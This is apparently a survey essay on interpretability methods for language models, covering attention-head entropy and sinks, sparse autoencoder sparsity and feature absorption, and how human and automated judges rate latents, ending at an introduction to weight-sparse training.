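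An attention sink makes a head look highly focused even when the head adds little to the output. For example, attention weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have a normalised entropy of 0.12. If the first token is a sink with a value vector of length 0.05, and the others have value vectors of length 5, the sink contributes 0.97 × 0.05, or about 0.05, and each of the other tokens contributes 0.01 × 5, which is also 0.05. The sink gets 97% of the attention but contributes no more than any one of the other tokens, which a reader would ignore because of their low weights.

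Researchers have used low entropy both as a sign that an attention head is informative and as a sign that it is idle. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) describes experiments that kept the heads with the lowest entropy and switched off the rest, on the assumption that focused heads are more informative. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, included low entropy among twelve possible signs that a head is idle. They chose not to test high entropy as a sign because heads in early layers often spread their attention widely, and early layers tend to be important.

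Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested their twelve signs on 14 language models by setting the suspected heads to zero while the models answered multiple-choice exam questions. On average, they could switch off more than 12% of the heads on each input and keep accuracy within 1% of the original. The size of a head's output, relative to others in its layer, was the best sign in eight models and among the top three in 13. Checking only for attention to the first token would have missed idle heads amounting to more than 7% of the total.

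Removing heads with strong sinks usually has little effect, but it can sometimes do serious harm. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, removed heads one at a time from three models. Removing those with the most weight on the start marker usually made almost no difference to exam accuracy, except in some early layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the top eighth of such heads from Gemma-3-4B lowered its average score on eight tests only from 64.8% to 64.1%, but removing a quarter from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its exam accuracy from 65.3% to 52.4%.

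Comparing entropy between models can also mislead. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) reports that attention entropy falls when a model is trained on longer texts, even when the entropy is measured on texts of the same length. Lower entropy may therefore be due to the training data and unrelated to how easy the model is to understand.

Within one model, a researcher can look for sinks by checking for tokens with a high attention weight and a small value vector, as *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) recommends. The check has to cover every kind of text the researcher cares about, because a head can be idle on one kind and useful on another. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) reports that switching off one head in Llama 2 made almost no difference on Wikipedia articles but significantly worsened the model's predictions on computer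 code.

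## Sparser features from sparse autoencoders and how well people read them

Unlike SoLU and sparse attention, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) leaves the language model unchanged and only rewrites its activations as a sum of a few features. Researchers call each feature in the SAE's dictionary a latent and measure sparsity by L0, which here means the average number of latents active on a token. Because they can choose the L0, SAEs seem well suited to testing whether sparser features are easier to understand. But the studies with human participants mostly compare latents with neurons, or people with automated judges, and researchers have mostly used automated judges to test the effect of L0.

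### Training a sparse autoencoder

Researchers run a language model on a large amount of text and record the activations of one part of it, such as the residual stream after a certain layer. This gives a list of numbers, x, for each token. The SAE processes each list in two steps:

1. The encoder computes one activation per latent, f = ReLU(Wx + b), where training sets the numbers in W and b, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero.
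2. The decoder has a direction v for each latent, which is a list as long as x. It adds up these directions in proportion to the activations to get a reconstruction, x̂ = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + c, where c is the same for every token.

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise

squared distance between x and x̂ + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, since the activations are never negative. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active. Training could shrink the penalty by making every activation tiny and every direction long, so researchers fix the length of each direction at one.

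In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs of this kind on Pythia-70M, a small language model, using about 2 billion tokens. Each dictionary had 64 times as many latents as x has numbers. The reconstructions missed 1% to 15% of the variation in x, so even understanding the latents perfectly would leave part of the model unexplained.

The penalty controls L0 only indirectly. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest activations on each token, which sets L0 directly without a penalty. A BatchTopK SAE keeps an average of k per token over a batch of text, so some tokens can use more latents than others.

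Lowering L0 gives each token a shorter description and usually a less accurate one. It can also change what the latents mean. Suppose the model represents the word "short" by adding 3 units of a "starts with S" direction to 4 units of a direction for the word itself, at right angles to the first. The sum has length 5, so an SAE can reconstruct it perfectly in two ways:

| Latents used for "short" | L0 | L1 |
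|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" (3) and "short" (4) | 2 | 7 |
| One latent that combines both (5) | 1 | 5 |

Using the combined latent lowers both measures. If the SAE learns it, the "starts with S" latent does not activate on "short", although it still activates on most other words that begin with S. This is called feature absorption. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *C2R*, for a simplified case with two latents, that the L1 penalty and TopK both favour absorption, because they apply to each token separately and do not reward a latent for activating consistently across tokens. According to *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), SAEs whose L0 is too low also mix features that merely tend to occur together.

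### Rating latents from 0 to 100

Marks and colleagues asked people to describe neurons and SAE latents in writing and rate their interpretability from 0 to 100. For each unit, the raters saw the tokens that activated it most strongly, the predictions that changed most when the researchers ablated it, and passages shaded to show its activations. Some units were chosen at random. The others were the 30 with the largest estimated effect on one of two tasks: choosing the right verb form after a long subject, or using short biographies to tell professions apart.

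| Units rated | Neurons | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| Most important for verb forms | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| Most important for professions | 36.0 | 81.5 |

People rated random latents 20 points higher than random neurons, and the gap was larger for units that mattered to a task. This is direct human evidence that SAEs produce more readable units, but it has weaknesses. Marks and colleagues call the raters crowdworkers, but recruited them from an online group of machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety, and do not report how many took part. They also use "neuron" for any single position in a list of activations, including positions in the residual stream. There is less reason to expect those positions to have a meaning of their own than to expect it of MLP neurons, so the neurons may have been a weak baseline.

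Ratings also measure how well people think they understand a unit, and nobody tested whether their descriptions were correct. The raters often described a latent by its topic, such as politics, and overlooked a grammatical pattern, such as plural nouns. This may be one reason the latents for professions scored so much higher than those for verb forms, since many of the profession latents respond to obvious things like nursing or women's names.

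The SAEs' average L0 ranged from 3 to 215, depending on which part of the model they covered. Marks and colleagues did not compare ratings across these values, and doing so would have mixed the effect of L0 with differences between layers. Their study shows that people prefer latents to neurons, but not whether they would prefer the latents of a sparser SAE.

### Finding the odd one out

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, replaced ratings with a test that has right and wrong answers. They showed a judge five short passages with some tokens highlighted. Four activated the same latent. The fifth, the intruder, did not, and its highlights were random. The judge had to pick out the intruder, and guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

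The intruder test does not need a written description of the latent. In the usual autointerp procedure, a latent can score badly because the explainer described it poorly, even if anyone looking at the passages would see the pattern. The intruder test also covers weak activations, because the researchers divided each latent's activations into ten bands by strength and took all four passages from one randomly chosen band.

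Paulo and Belrose served as the human judges themselves. They tested 56 latents from four SAEs, each trained on a different layer of SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters, and found the intruder 65% of the time. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Accuracy averaged 78% on the strongest activations and was lower on weak ones, though still better than chance.

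A variant of the test suggests that a latent's weak activations often mean something different from its strong ones. All five passages activated the latent, but the intruder came from a different band of activation strength. If strength made no difference to meaning, picking the intruder would be a guess, right 20% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B, a language model, found a passage from the weakest band among four from the strongest 51% of the time. This fits the later doubts about the SoLU ratings, which relied on the strongest activations.

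The main test used unrelated passages as intruders, which makes it easier than it might seem. If a latent responds only to mentions of a supreme court, someone who thinks it responds to any legal text will still find the intruder. The test measures whether people can see a common pattern, but not how precisely they can define it.

All four SAEs had 32 active latents per token, so this study could not show an effect of L0 either.

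### Can a language model judge in place of people?

Paulo and Belrose gave the same latents to several language models. Across the 56 latents, the correlation with human accuracy was 0.84 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.77 to 0.83 for other large models, and 0.64 for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model tested. People mostly did better than the models, which suggests that the models were not relying on patterns too complicated for a person to see.

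With 56 latents, a measured correlation of 0.84 is compatible with a true value from about 0.74 to 0.90. The scores for individual latents are much less certain. Each human score rests on 10 to 20 answers, so a latent that people would get right 65% of the time in the long run could easily score 53% or 77%. On a smaller set of 40 latents, with only three to five questions each, the two human judges' scores had a correlation of 0.87. Claude's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with one judge's and 0.69 with the other's, so how well Claude seems to stand in for people depends partly on which judge it is compared with.

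The larger language models agreed with one another slightly more than with the human judges, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.91. This may be partly because they answered more questions per latent, which makes their scores less noisy. But they may also share tendencies that people lack, so comparing language models with one another can't replace comparing them with people.

Jin and colleagues had three non-specialists with high-school-level English carry out the ordinary autointerp procedure. Each annotator studied 30 latents from SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, acting as both explainer and judge, and made predictions for 15 new passages per latent, or 450 in total. The automated judge, GPT-5-mini, made the same prediction as the annotators 97.3% of the time. Its scores for the latents correlated with the annotators' scores at 0.74 on average, with a range of 0.63 to 0.86.

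The first figure looks much better than the second because most of the questions were easy. If a latent responds to words for round shapes, almost anyone can tell that a passage about a lobbyist will not activate it. The two kinds of judge can agree on nearly every question but still disagree about which latents are clearest, because that depends on the few hard questions. One changed answer moves a latent's score by almost seven points. With only 30 latents, a measured correlation of 0.74 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.52 to 0.87.

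The latents came from SAEs with five L0 settings, which is the variation a human test of sparsity would need. But Jin and colleagues used the study to validate the automated judge, and report only how well it agreed with people, not how well people did at each setting. If the latents were evenly divided, there were about six per setting. If scores for latents with the same L0 typically differ by ten points, that is too few to detect a difference between settings of less than about a dozen points.

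These studies justify using a language model as a judge to separate clearly readable latents from clearly unreadable ones, or averaging its scores over many latents so that random errors cancel, but not relying on it for small differences between SAEs. The judge could rank the latents within each SAE much as people do and still score sparser SAEs too high, for example because their latents have narrower meanings that fit in one sentence. Averaging over more latents would not remove this bias. Researchers would have to compare the judge's scores with people's separately at each L0 to detect it.

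### Autointerp scores at different L0

The broadest evidence on L0 comes from automated judges. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and evaluated them on eight tests. The SAEs had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and their L0 ranged from 20 to 1,000. GPT-4o mini carried out the autointerp test on up to 1,000 latents per SAE.

Karvonen and colleagues conclude that a lower L0 "often helps human interpretability", although no people took part in this test. A lower L0 improved autointerp scores, but it also made reconstructions less accurate, made it harder to change one fact in the model without disturbing others, and increased absorption, which is itself a failure of interpretability. The researchers suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a reasonable compromise.

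The autointerp test is poorly suited to detecting absorption. For each latent, the judge is given four passages that activate it and ten random ones. Suppose a latent responds to every mammal except pigs, because another latent has absorbed them, and its description is "mammals". The description will lead to a wrong answer only if one of the random passages mentions pigs and no other mammal. Most tests will include no such passage, so the latent will get a perfect score.

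The small number of positive cases also makes the scores look high. A judge that always answered "none" would be right on the ten random passages and score 71%. One that recognised only half of the activating passages, with no false alarms, would score 86%. A difference of a few points between two SAEs can therefore mean that the judge recognised substantially more of the activating passages for one than for the other. It can also be due to chance. When Jin and colleagues trained the same BatchTopK SAE five times from different random starting points, its average score was 0.931, with an uncertainty of about 0.01.

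One SAE design kept its score while using four times as many latents. Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, trained an SAE on Gemma-2-2B to reconstruct each activation from its strongest latent alone, from its two strongest, and so on up to 128. The training loss was

(E₁ + E₂ + … + E₁₂₈) / 128

where Eⱼ is the reconstruction error when only the j strongest latents are active. An ordinary TopK SAE with k = 128 minimises only E₁₂₈, so it has no reason to make its strongest latents useful on their own.

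The hierarchical SAE's autointerp score was almost the same with 128 active latents as with 32, while ordinary TopK and BatchTopK SAEs tended to score lower when trained with 128 than with 32. Balagansky and colleagues used the same set of latents for both hierarchical scores and changed only how many were active, but they compared separately trained ordinary SAEs. The hierarchical result therefore shows that activating another 96 latents on each token does not necessarily make the latents harder to describe. It does not show how an SAE trained with only 32 active latents would score.

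Even so, this result counts against treating L0 as the cause of readability. If the training objective can keep the score steady while L0 quadruples, the lower scores of ordinary SAEs at high L0 may come from how they distribute information among latents. Scores for the autoencoders trained on a vision model also hardly changed once L0 had fallen below about 100. Balagansky and colleagues tested a single language model with an automated judge, and say that user studies are still needed.

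A high autointerp score doesn't guarantee usefulness either. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied 90 SAEs in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* and found only a weak relationship between this score and how well the latents could steer a model's output.

### A sparsity penalty inside the interpretability score

Autointerp is expensive at scale, and its results can change with the choice of language model or prompt. Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025), in *CE-Bench*, proposed a score that needs no language model as judge. They had GPT-4.1 write 5,000 pairs of contrasting stories about 1,000 subjects, such as one story about an immensely powerful computer and another about a useless device. They ran each pair through a language model and its SAE, and averaged each latent's activation over each story. Two quantities make up the basic score:

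- contrast (C), the largest difference that any latent shows between the two stories
- independence (I), the largest difference between any latent's activation on this pair and its average over all pairs

On this view, a good SAE has some latent that distinguishes the stories and some latent that responds specifically to their subject. Both quantities are maximums over the latents, so the score depends on one or two latents for each pair of stories, and the thousands of others a person might have to read don't affect it.

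Gulko and colleagues checked the basic score against SAEBench's autointerp scores for 48 SAEs. They then subtracted a penalty based on sparsity (S) because they had noticed in early experiments that S was related to interpretability. They call S "sparsity", but it seems to be higher when more latents are active, so subtracting it favors SAEs with a low L0.

| Formula | Pairs of SAEs ranked as in SAEBench | Correlation with SAEBench |
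|---|---|---|
| C + I | 70.1% | 0.60 |
| C + I − S | 75.5% | 0.62 |
| C + I − 0.25 × S | 77.3% | 0.70 |

They chose the weight of 0.25 because it gave the best agreement on the same SAEs they report results for, so the improvement is probably somewhat exaggerated.

The penalty also makes the score circular as evidence about sparsity. If two SAEs have the same contrast and independence, the one with the lower S scores higher by definition. Anyone who used CE-Bench to show that sparser SAEs are more interpretable would partly be measuring the effect of the penalty. Gulko and colleagues plot their scores against S and report a negative relationship, but the penalty itself produces some of it.

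The better agreement with SAEBench shows only that autointerp scores vary with L0, which SAEBench had already found. It doesn't show that people's understanding varies in the same way, so it isn't enough to justify the penalty. The evidence linking CE-Bench to people's understanding is indirect. CE-Bench's correlation with autointerp is 0.70, and the best correlation between a language model and people, on the intruder test, is 0.84. Even if both figures came from the same SAEs and the same test, the correlation between CE-Bench and people could be anywhere from about 0.21 to 0.98.

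### Larger dictionaries and concepts that people have labelled

Another way to involve people is to use labels they have already produced. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used two collections of labelled photographs, one of birds, with labels for attributes such as a striped belly, and one of everyday scenes, with labels for the objects in them. They trained SAEs on the outputs of two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, and searched for latents that were active on the photographs people had given a particular label. They let up to three latents together match one label, since an SAE may split "striped belly" into one latent for stripes and another for bellies.

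A latent can match a label by accident. If striped birds usually sit in reeds, a latent for reeds will look like a latent for stripes. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change one attribute in a photograph, for example turning a plain breast into a spotted one, and removed faulty edits by hand. They then checked whether the latents matched to the new attribute switched on and those matched to the old one switched off.

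They varied the dictionary from 128 to 4,096 latents. For the SAEs trained on CLIP's outputs, the results depended on the design and the photographs:

- On birds, BatchTopK SAEs matched the labels best with 512 latents, and Matryoshka SAEs, which contain smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones, did so with 256. Both then got worse, and their response to edits followed the same pattern.
- TopK SAEs matched the bird labels better and better up to 2,048 latents, but their response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply.
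- On everyday scenes, matching improved with size for every design before levelling off. The response to edits eventually declined for all of them except Matryoshka.

Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size, whereas larger dictionaries generally had higher autointerp scores in SAEBench. The SAEBench results come from a different kind of model and much larger dictionaries, but both findings can be right. As a dictionary grows, a latent for mathematics may split into latents for algebra, geometry and other branches. Each of these is easy to describe, so the autointerp score rises, but none of them covers the concept that a person would have named.

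In their main experiments, Klotz and colleagues kept 32 latents active whatever the size of the dictionary, in all designs but one, so L0 would not show the change. The average latent is active on a quarter of the photographs in a dictionary of 128 latents, and on fewer than one in a hundred in a dictionary of 4,096. Yet for several designs, the latents in the larger dictionary follow the edits less well.

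The labels come from people rather than a language model, but they are a limited stand-in for human judgement. Nobody looked at the latents, and a latent with a clear meaning gets no credit if its concept is not on the list. Klotz and colleagues also varied the number of active latents. Moderate numbers gave the best balance between matching the labels and responding to the edits, so the sparsest SAEs were not the most interpretable by this standard.

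## Readable features that may not be the model's own

A latent can have a clear meaning without being one of the units the model computes with. Training rewards an SAE for reconstructing activations from a few latents, regardless of how later layers use those activations. So the latents might describe the model's computation, the text it was reading, or a shortcut that the limit on active latents encourages. To tell these apart, researchers need cases where they know the right answer or what a meaningless one looks like.

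### Looking for features that researchers planted

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features. Each feature was a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and each example combined about 20 of them. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, which matched the total number of features and the approximate number in each example. To see which features the SAEs had found, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between each feature's direction and that of the nearest latent. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles.

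In the first version, all the features were equally common. Three designs (BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU, which learns an activation threshold for each latent) explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a similarity above 0.8 to any latent. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on active latents in every example allows fewer alternative solutions during training.

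In the second version, the features' frequencies varied, as they seem to in real models. The most common feature appeared in about one example in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones. The most common 9% of features account for nearly 60% of feature activity, and the most common 43% for almost 99%. Because rare features hardly affect the average error, an SAE can reconstruct typical activations well while missing most of the features, possibly including the one that someone overseeing the model most needs to see.

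The planted features were independent, unlike real features. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again came closest to the true ones. Its advantage did not carry over to a real language model, where TopK SAEs with random parts scored nearly as well as fully trained ones.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues asked how well an SAE could score if part of it was unable to learn. They tested three such baselines:

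- The frozen decoder gives every latent a fixed random direction. Only the encoder, which determines when each latent is active, can learn. If this baseline does well on a test, the test does not require latents to point in directions that the model uses.
- The soft-frozen decoder also starts with random directions. They can move during training, but their cosine similarity to the starting direction has to stay at 0.8 or above.
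- The frozen encoder has fixed random weights, so the SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the directions. If it does well, the test does not require latents to have learned when to activate.

According to the paper's summary, the baselines scored close to trained SAEs on autointerp (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The probing score is the accuracy of the latent that best predicts a concept, such as positive sentiment. Guessing would score 0.50. The editing test replaces some of the latents' values for "Paris" with their values for "Tokyo". After the edit, the model should place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

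No single baseline achieved all of these results. The table gives average scores for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, trained on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
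| Frozen encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder came closest in probing but did much worse in editing, while the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse. The researchers gave the frozen decoder in the table some advantage by drawing its random directions to match the overall spread of Gemma's activations.

The probing scores are still a reason for caution, because a search over more than 70,000 latents will find some that correlate with a concept by chance, even if training has not shaped when they activate.

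### Does a partly frozen autoencoder still learn?

For autointerp, it is largely right to object that a partly frozen SAE can still learn a great deal with its free parts. The test depends only on when a latent is active, and the encoder is free to learn that in both of the baselines that restrict the decoder. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder instead, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7, where guessing would score 0.5. Readable latents therefore depended on learning but not on meaningful directions, so a clear label is no evidence that a latent's direction has any meaning in the model.

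The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point has this form:

0.8 × starting direction + 0.6 × learned direction

The two parts are at right angles, so if one has length 0.8, the other has length 0.6 (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a similarity of about 0.02 to any given feature. If the learned part points straight at a feature, the latent's similarity to that feature is about 0.6, or 30 times as high. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen latent has practically no chance of reaching a given feature's exact direction, but it may not need to do so to be useful for editing.

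The editing scores support this reply. Freezing the directions completely, from the same kind of random start, lowered the score from 0.73 to 0.56. Across two models and two SAE designs, trained SAEs were significantly better at editing in 20 of 30 comparisons with the baselines. All 20 were against baselines with fully frozen parts rather than the soft-frozen decoder. Each comparison used only three training runs, so the other ten comparisons do not show that the scores were equal.

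The same arithmetic raises a doubt about ordinary SAEs. In one fully trained JumpReLU SAE, many directions still had a similarity of around 0.8 to their random starting points after a tenth of the training. The SAE already explained 82% of the variance by then, and it explained 86% at the end. If those directions moved little after that point, a large part of each one was left over from the random start.

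The team's results on the other two layers are less informative about editing. An edit that changed nothing should score about 0.5, because none of the intended facts would change and all the others would stay the same. On a later layer of Gemma and a middle layer of Llama-3-8B, trained SAEs scored 0.51 to 0.53 and the baselines 0.48 to 0.52. The baselines nearly matched the trained SAEs only because none of them could do the task. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against SAEs.

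### Language models with random weights

A more drastic test is to randomise the language model itself. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B described 100 latents and used the descriptions to predict which tokens activated them.

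In the largest model, the autointerp scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores were near chance only in a control condition where fresh noise replaced every token's input, so the same word had a different input each time.

A random network can produce readable latents because it does not erase the structure of its input. Suppose the input to a layer combines two features, a₁f₁ + a₂f₂. Multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

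W(a₁f₁ + a₂f₂) = a₁(Wf₁) + a₂(Wf₂)

The directions have changed, but the same two features are present in the same amounts, and an SAE can still find them. In a language model with random weights, these features come from the text. Many latents each respond to one word, which makes them very easy to describe. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make their inputs sparser, but leave open which effect matters more.

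One of their measures, the entropy of each latent's activation across different tokens, did separate the trained model from the random ones. This entropy is low when a latent responds to only one or a few tokens. In the trained model, it rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, which had learned nothing, it stayed lower, so their latents were more compact by this measure.

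These results don't rule out that SAEs also find what a model has learned, and Heap and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They point out that Bricken and colleagues found clearly different autointerp scores for trained and random one-layer models. The random versions of the smallest Pythia models also scored relatively low. In earlier work on transformers that play chess, SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. A contributor to the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reported that Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks, who both worked on SAEBench, considered the result valid but thought the autointerp procedure partly explained it. This explanation is a better defense of SAEs than of autointerp scores, which rate a latent for a single word as highly as one for an abstract idea.

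Tests based on human concepts can better distinguish trained SAEs from untrained or random baselines. Klotz and colleagues compared their trained vision SAEs with an untrained SAE and with random activations. The score for responding correctly to edited photographs fell to nearly zero for both, and the match with people's labels also dropped clearly. Two existing monosemanticity scores hardly changed.

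### A budget of one active latent

A trained SAE on a trained model can still divide the model's features up wrongly, and a tight limit on active latents makes this more likely. Suppose a model represents mathematics and algebra with two perpendicular directions, and the algebra feature is active only when the mathematics feature is. If each feature has a strength of 1 when active, the activations are (1, 0) for a word about geometry and (1, 1) for a word about algebra. An SAE has two latents but can use only one per word. The table compares two dictionaries it could learn.

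| Word | Activations | Latents for (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Latents for (1, 0) and (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | (1, 0) | (1, 0), no error | (1, 0), no error |
| Algebra | (1, 1) | (1, 0), squared error 1 | (1, 1), no error |

The first dictionary has the model's own features, but training will select the second because the second makes no errors. The second dictionary's second latent merges the two features. Its first latent looks like a mathematics latent but does not activate whenever the topic is algebra, which is feature absorption, the problem described earlier with the word "short".

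Both latents in the second dictionary are easy to read. One is active on mathematical words and the other on words about algebra, so both would probably get high autointerp scores. But the first latent isn't active on algebra words, so using it to detect mathematics would miss all the algebra, and ablating it would leave the mathematics in algebra texts untouched.

With a budget of two latents, both dictionaries reconstruct the words perfectly, so reconstruction error no longer favours the wrong dictionary. An L1 penalty would still favour it, as it did with "short", so absorption can persist even when the budget is large enough for perfect reconstruction.

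### When L0 is too low

An SAE can merge features that tend to occur together, even if neither depends entirely on the other. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso simulated five features, with an average of two active at a time. The first feature tended to occur with each of the other four. They gave an SAE the correct dictionary, set its L0 to 1.8, below the true average, and continued training. The SAE moved away from the correct dictionary as the latents for the other four features each took on some of the first. This reduces the error on examples where the SAE has no room for the first feature's own latent.

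Features that rarely occur together cause the opposite problem. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reversed the correlations, and the four latents took on a negative amount of the fifth feature. They warn that, because most pairs of topics rarely appear together, a latent for French poetry could end up with a meaningless negative component for Harry Potter.

In a larger simulation, 50 features were at right angles to one another and 11 were active on average. SAEs with an L0 of 11 learned all of them correctly. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features, yet the reconstruction error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 for the correct dictionary at the same L0. Researchers often choose between SAEs by comparing their errors at equal sparsity, which here would lead them to reject the correct dictionary. SAEs with too high an L0 also mixed features, but many of their latents remained correct.

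The right L0 is not enough, since three of the designs in the planted-feature experiment had it and still failed. That experiment put 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, where they overlapped, whereas these 50 features could all be at right angles to each other.

In real models, the right L0 is unknown. *Sparse but Wrong* proposes estimating it from how strongly the latents' directions overlap with ordinary activations, since a latent that mixes many features will overlap with almost any activation. In some layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. The SAEs also did best in probing at around that L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, and SAEBench suggested 50 to 150. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't consider their method a perfect guide, and they suspect that a single L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others.

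### Latents that miss matching texts

Autointerp procedures mostly start from texts that activate a latent, so they are poor at finding texts that should activate it but don't. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested for such gaps directly in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They showed a language model 15 passages that activated a latent and had the model write ten new ones with the same kind of content. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. The test doesn't use a written description of the latent, so a bad description cannot lower the score.

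Of 10,000 latents sampled from an SAE with about a million, trained on Gemma 2 2B, 2,061 were active often enough to test and still responded to shortened versions of their own passages. Most were sensitive, but autointerp scores did not reliably identify the ones that weren't. Among the 1,347 latents with an autointerp score of at least 0.9, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that responded to a fifth or fewer.

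The language model might have written unsuitable passages, so people compared 62 passages that had failed to activate a latent with passages that did activate it, without knowing which were which. They judged 79% of the passages that had not activated the latent indistinguishable from its usual ones, compared with 83% of those that had. The researchers did at least some of the rating themselves, but the blinding makes the result fairly convincing.

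About 6% of the readable latents therefore missed at least half of the passages they should have activated on. The figure could differ for the rarer latents, which Tian and colleagues excluded. Their example is a latent that seems to respond to harmful requests. If its sensitivity is low, studying it shows how the model handles only some harmful requests, and a request that doesn't activate it may still be harmful.

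This problem is worse in sparser SAEs. At a given dictionary size, SAEs with a lower L0 had less sensitive latents on average, although a lower L0 improved autointerp scores in SAEBench. Larger dictionaries also reduced sensitivity, from 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million. Absorption would produce this pattern, since a larger dictionary has more specific latents that can fire in place of general ones, but the study did not establish how much of the decline it explains.

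### Polysemanticity in the most active latents

An average autointerp score counts every latent equally, although some contribute far more to the reconstruction than others. Zhang and Wang therefore sorted latents by dominance, their average share of the total activation, and compared the top quarter with the rest. They gave a language model a description of each latent and had it rank three passages, one each with low, medium and high activation. Random guessing would get the order right one time in six.

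Across more than 600 SAEs, the judge model ranked the passages correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the others. Zhang and Wang call this hidden polysemanticity, because an ordinary average would conceal it. The gap was small but appeared in 65% of the SAEs, and it was largest for BatchTopK and TopK, at 5 to 6 points. Gated and JumpReLU SAEs showed no significant gap, possibly because their L0 was high. The test used language models instead of people, but the dominant latents also did worse in simulations where the concepts were known and no judge was needed.

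In the typical SAE, dominant latents also had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active latent. Zhang and Wang describe a kind of duplication they call sharding, where several latents have almost the same direction but are active in different contexts. For example, an SAE might have separate colour latents for two kinds of sentence. Only one is active at a time, so L0 stays low, but a reader who sees one may not realise that the model represents colour in the same way in the other kind of sentence.

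### What causal tests support

Sharding also provides some evidence in favour of SAEs. In an SAE trained on Pythia-160M, one latent is active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". Their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74. Zhang and Wang added each direction to the model's activations at positions where neither latent was naturally active. Each addition made the word "aim" more likely in most of the 18 prompts. The directions therefore had a similar effect on the model's later layers, even though the latents' activation patterns differ.

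The editing test also favours trained SAEs. On Gemma's middle layer, they scored 0.72, compared with 0.64 or less for SAEs with a fully frozen part. This supports the claim that a trained dictionary separates some kinds of information that the model uses, such as a city's country and its language. The result does not show that each latent is a unit of the model's computation, because the test uses training to select which latents to swap and can select many at once.

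Many latents change when an SAE is retrained on the same data, which is another reason to doubt that individual latents are the model's units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on one part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting point. Only 30% of the latents were shared across the runs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that the latents that change between runs are more consistent as a group, because together they span subspaces that recur and have a lower rank than the full space.

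A group of latents may therefore capture something in the model even when the divisions within the group are arbitrary. Korznikov and colleagues are sceptical of this too, because the best baseline scored only 3% to 8% lower than trained SAEs when the probe could use five latents. They also object that researchers usually label and edit latents one at a time. If only the group captures something in the model, ablating a single latent to remove a concept may leave most of the concept in place.

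## Language models with most weights set to zero

A sparse autoencoder shortens the description of a model's activations but leaves all the model's connections in place. Weight-sparse training removes most of those connections. Researchers can then study the model directly, without a second network that might misrepresent it. They still have to show that people can follow the remaining connections, and that the model relies on the connections people follow.

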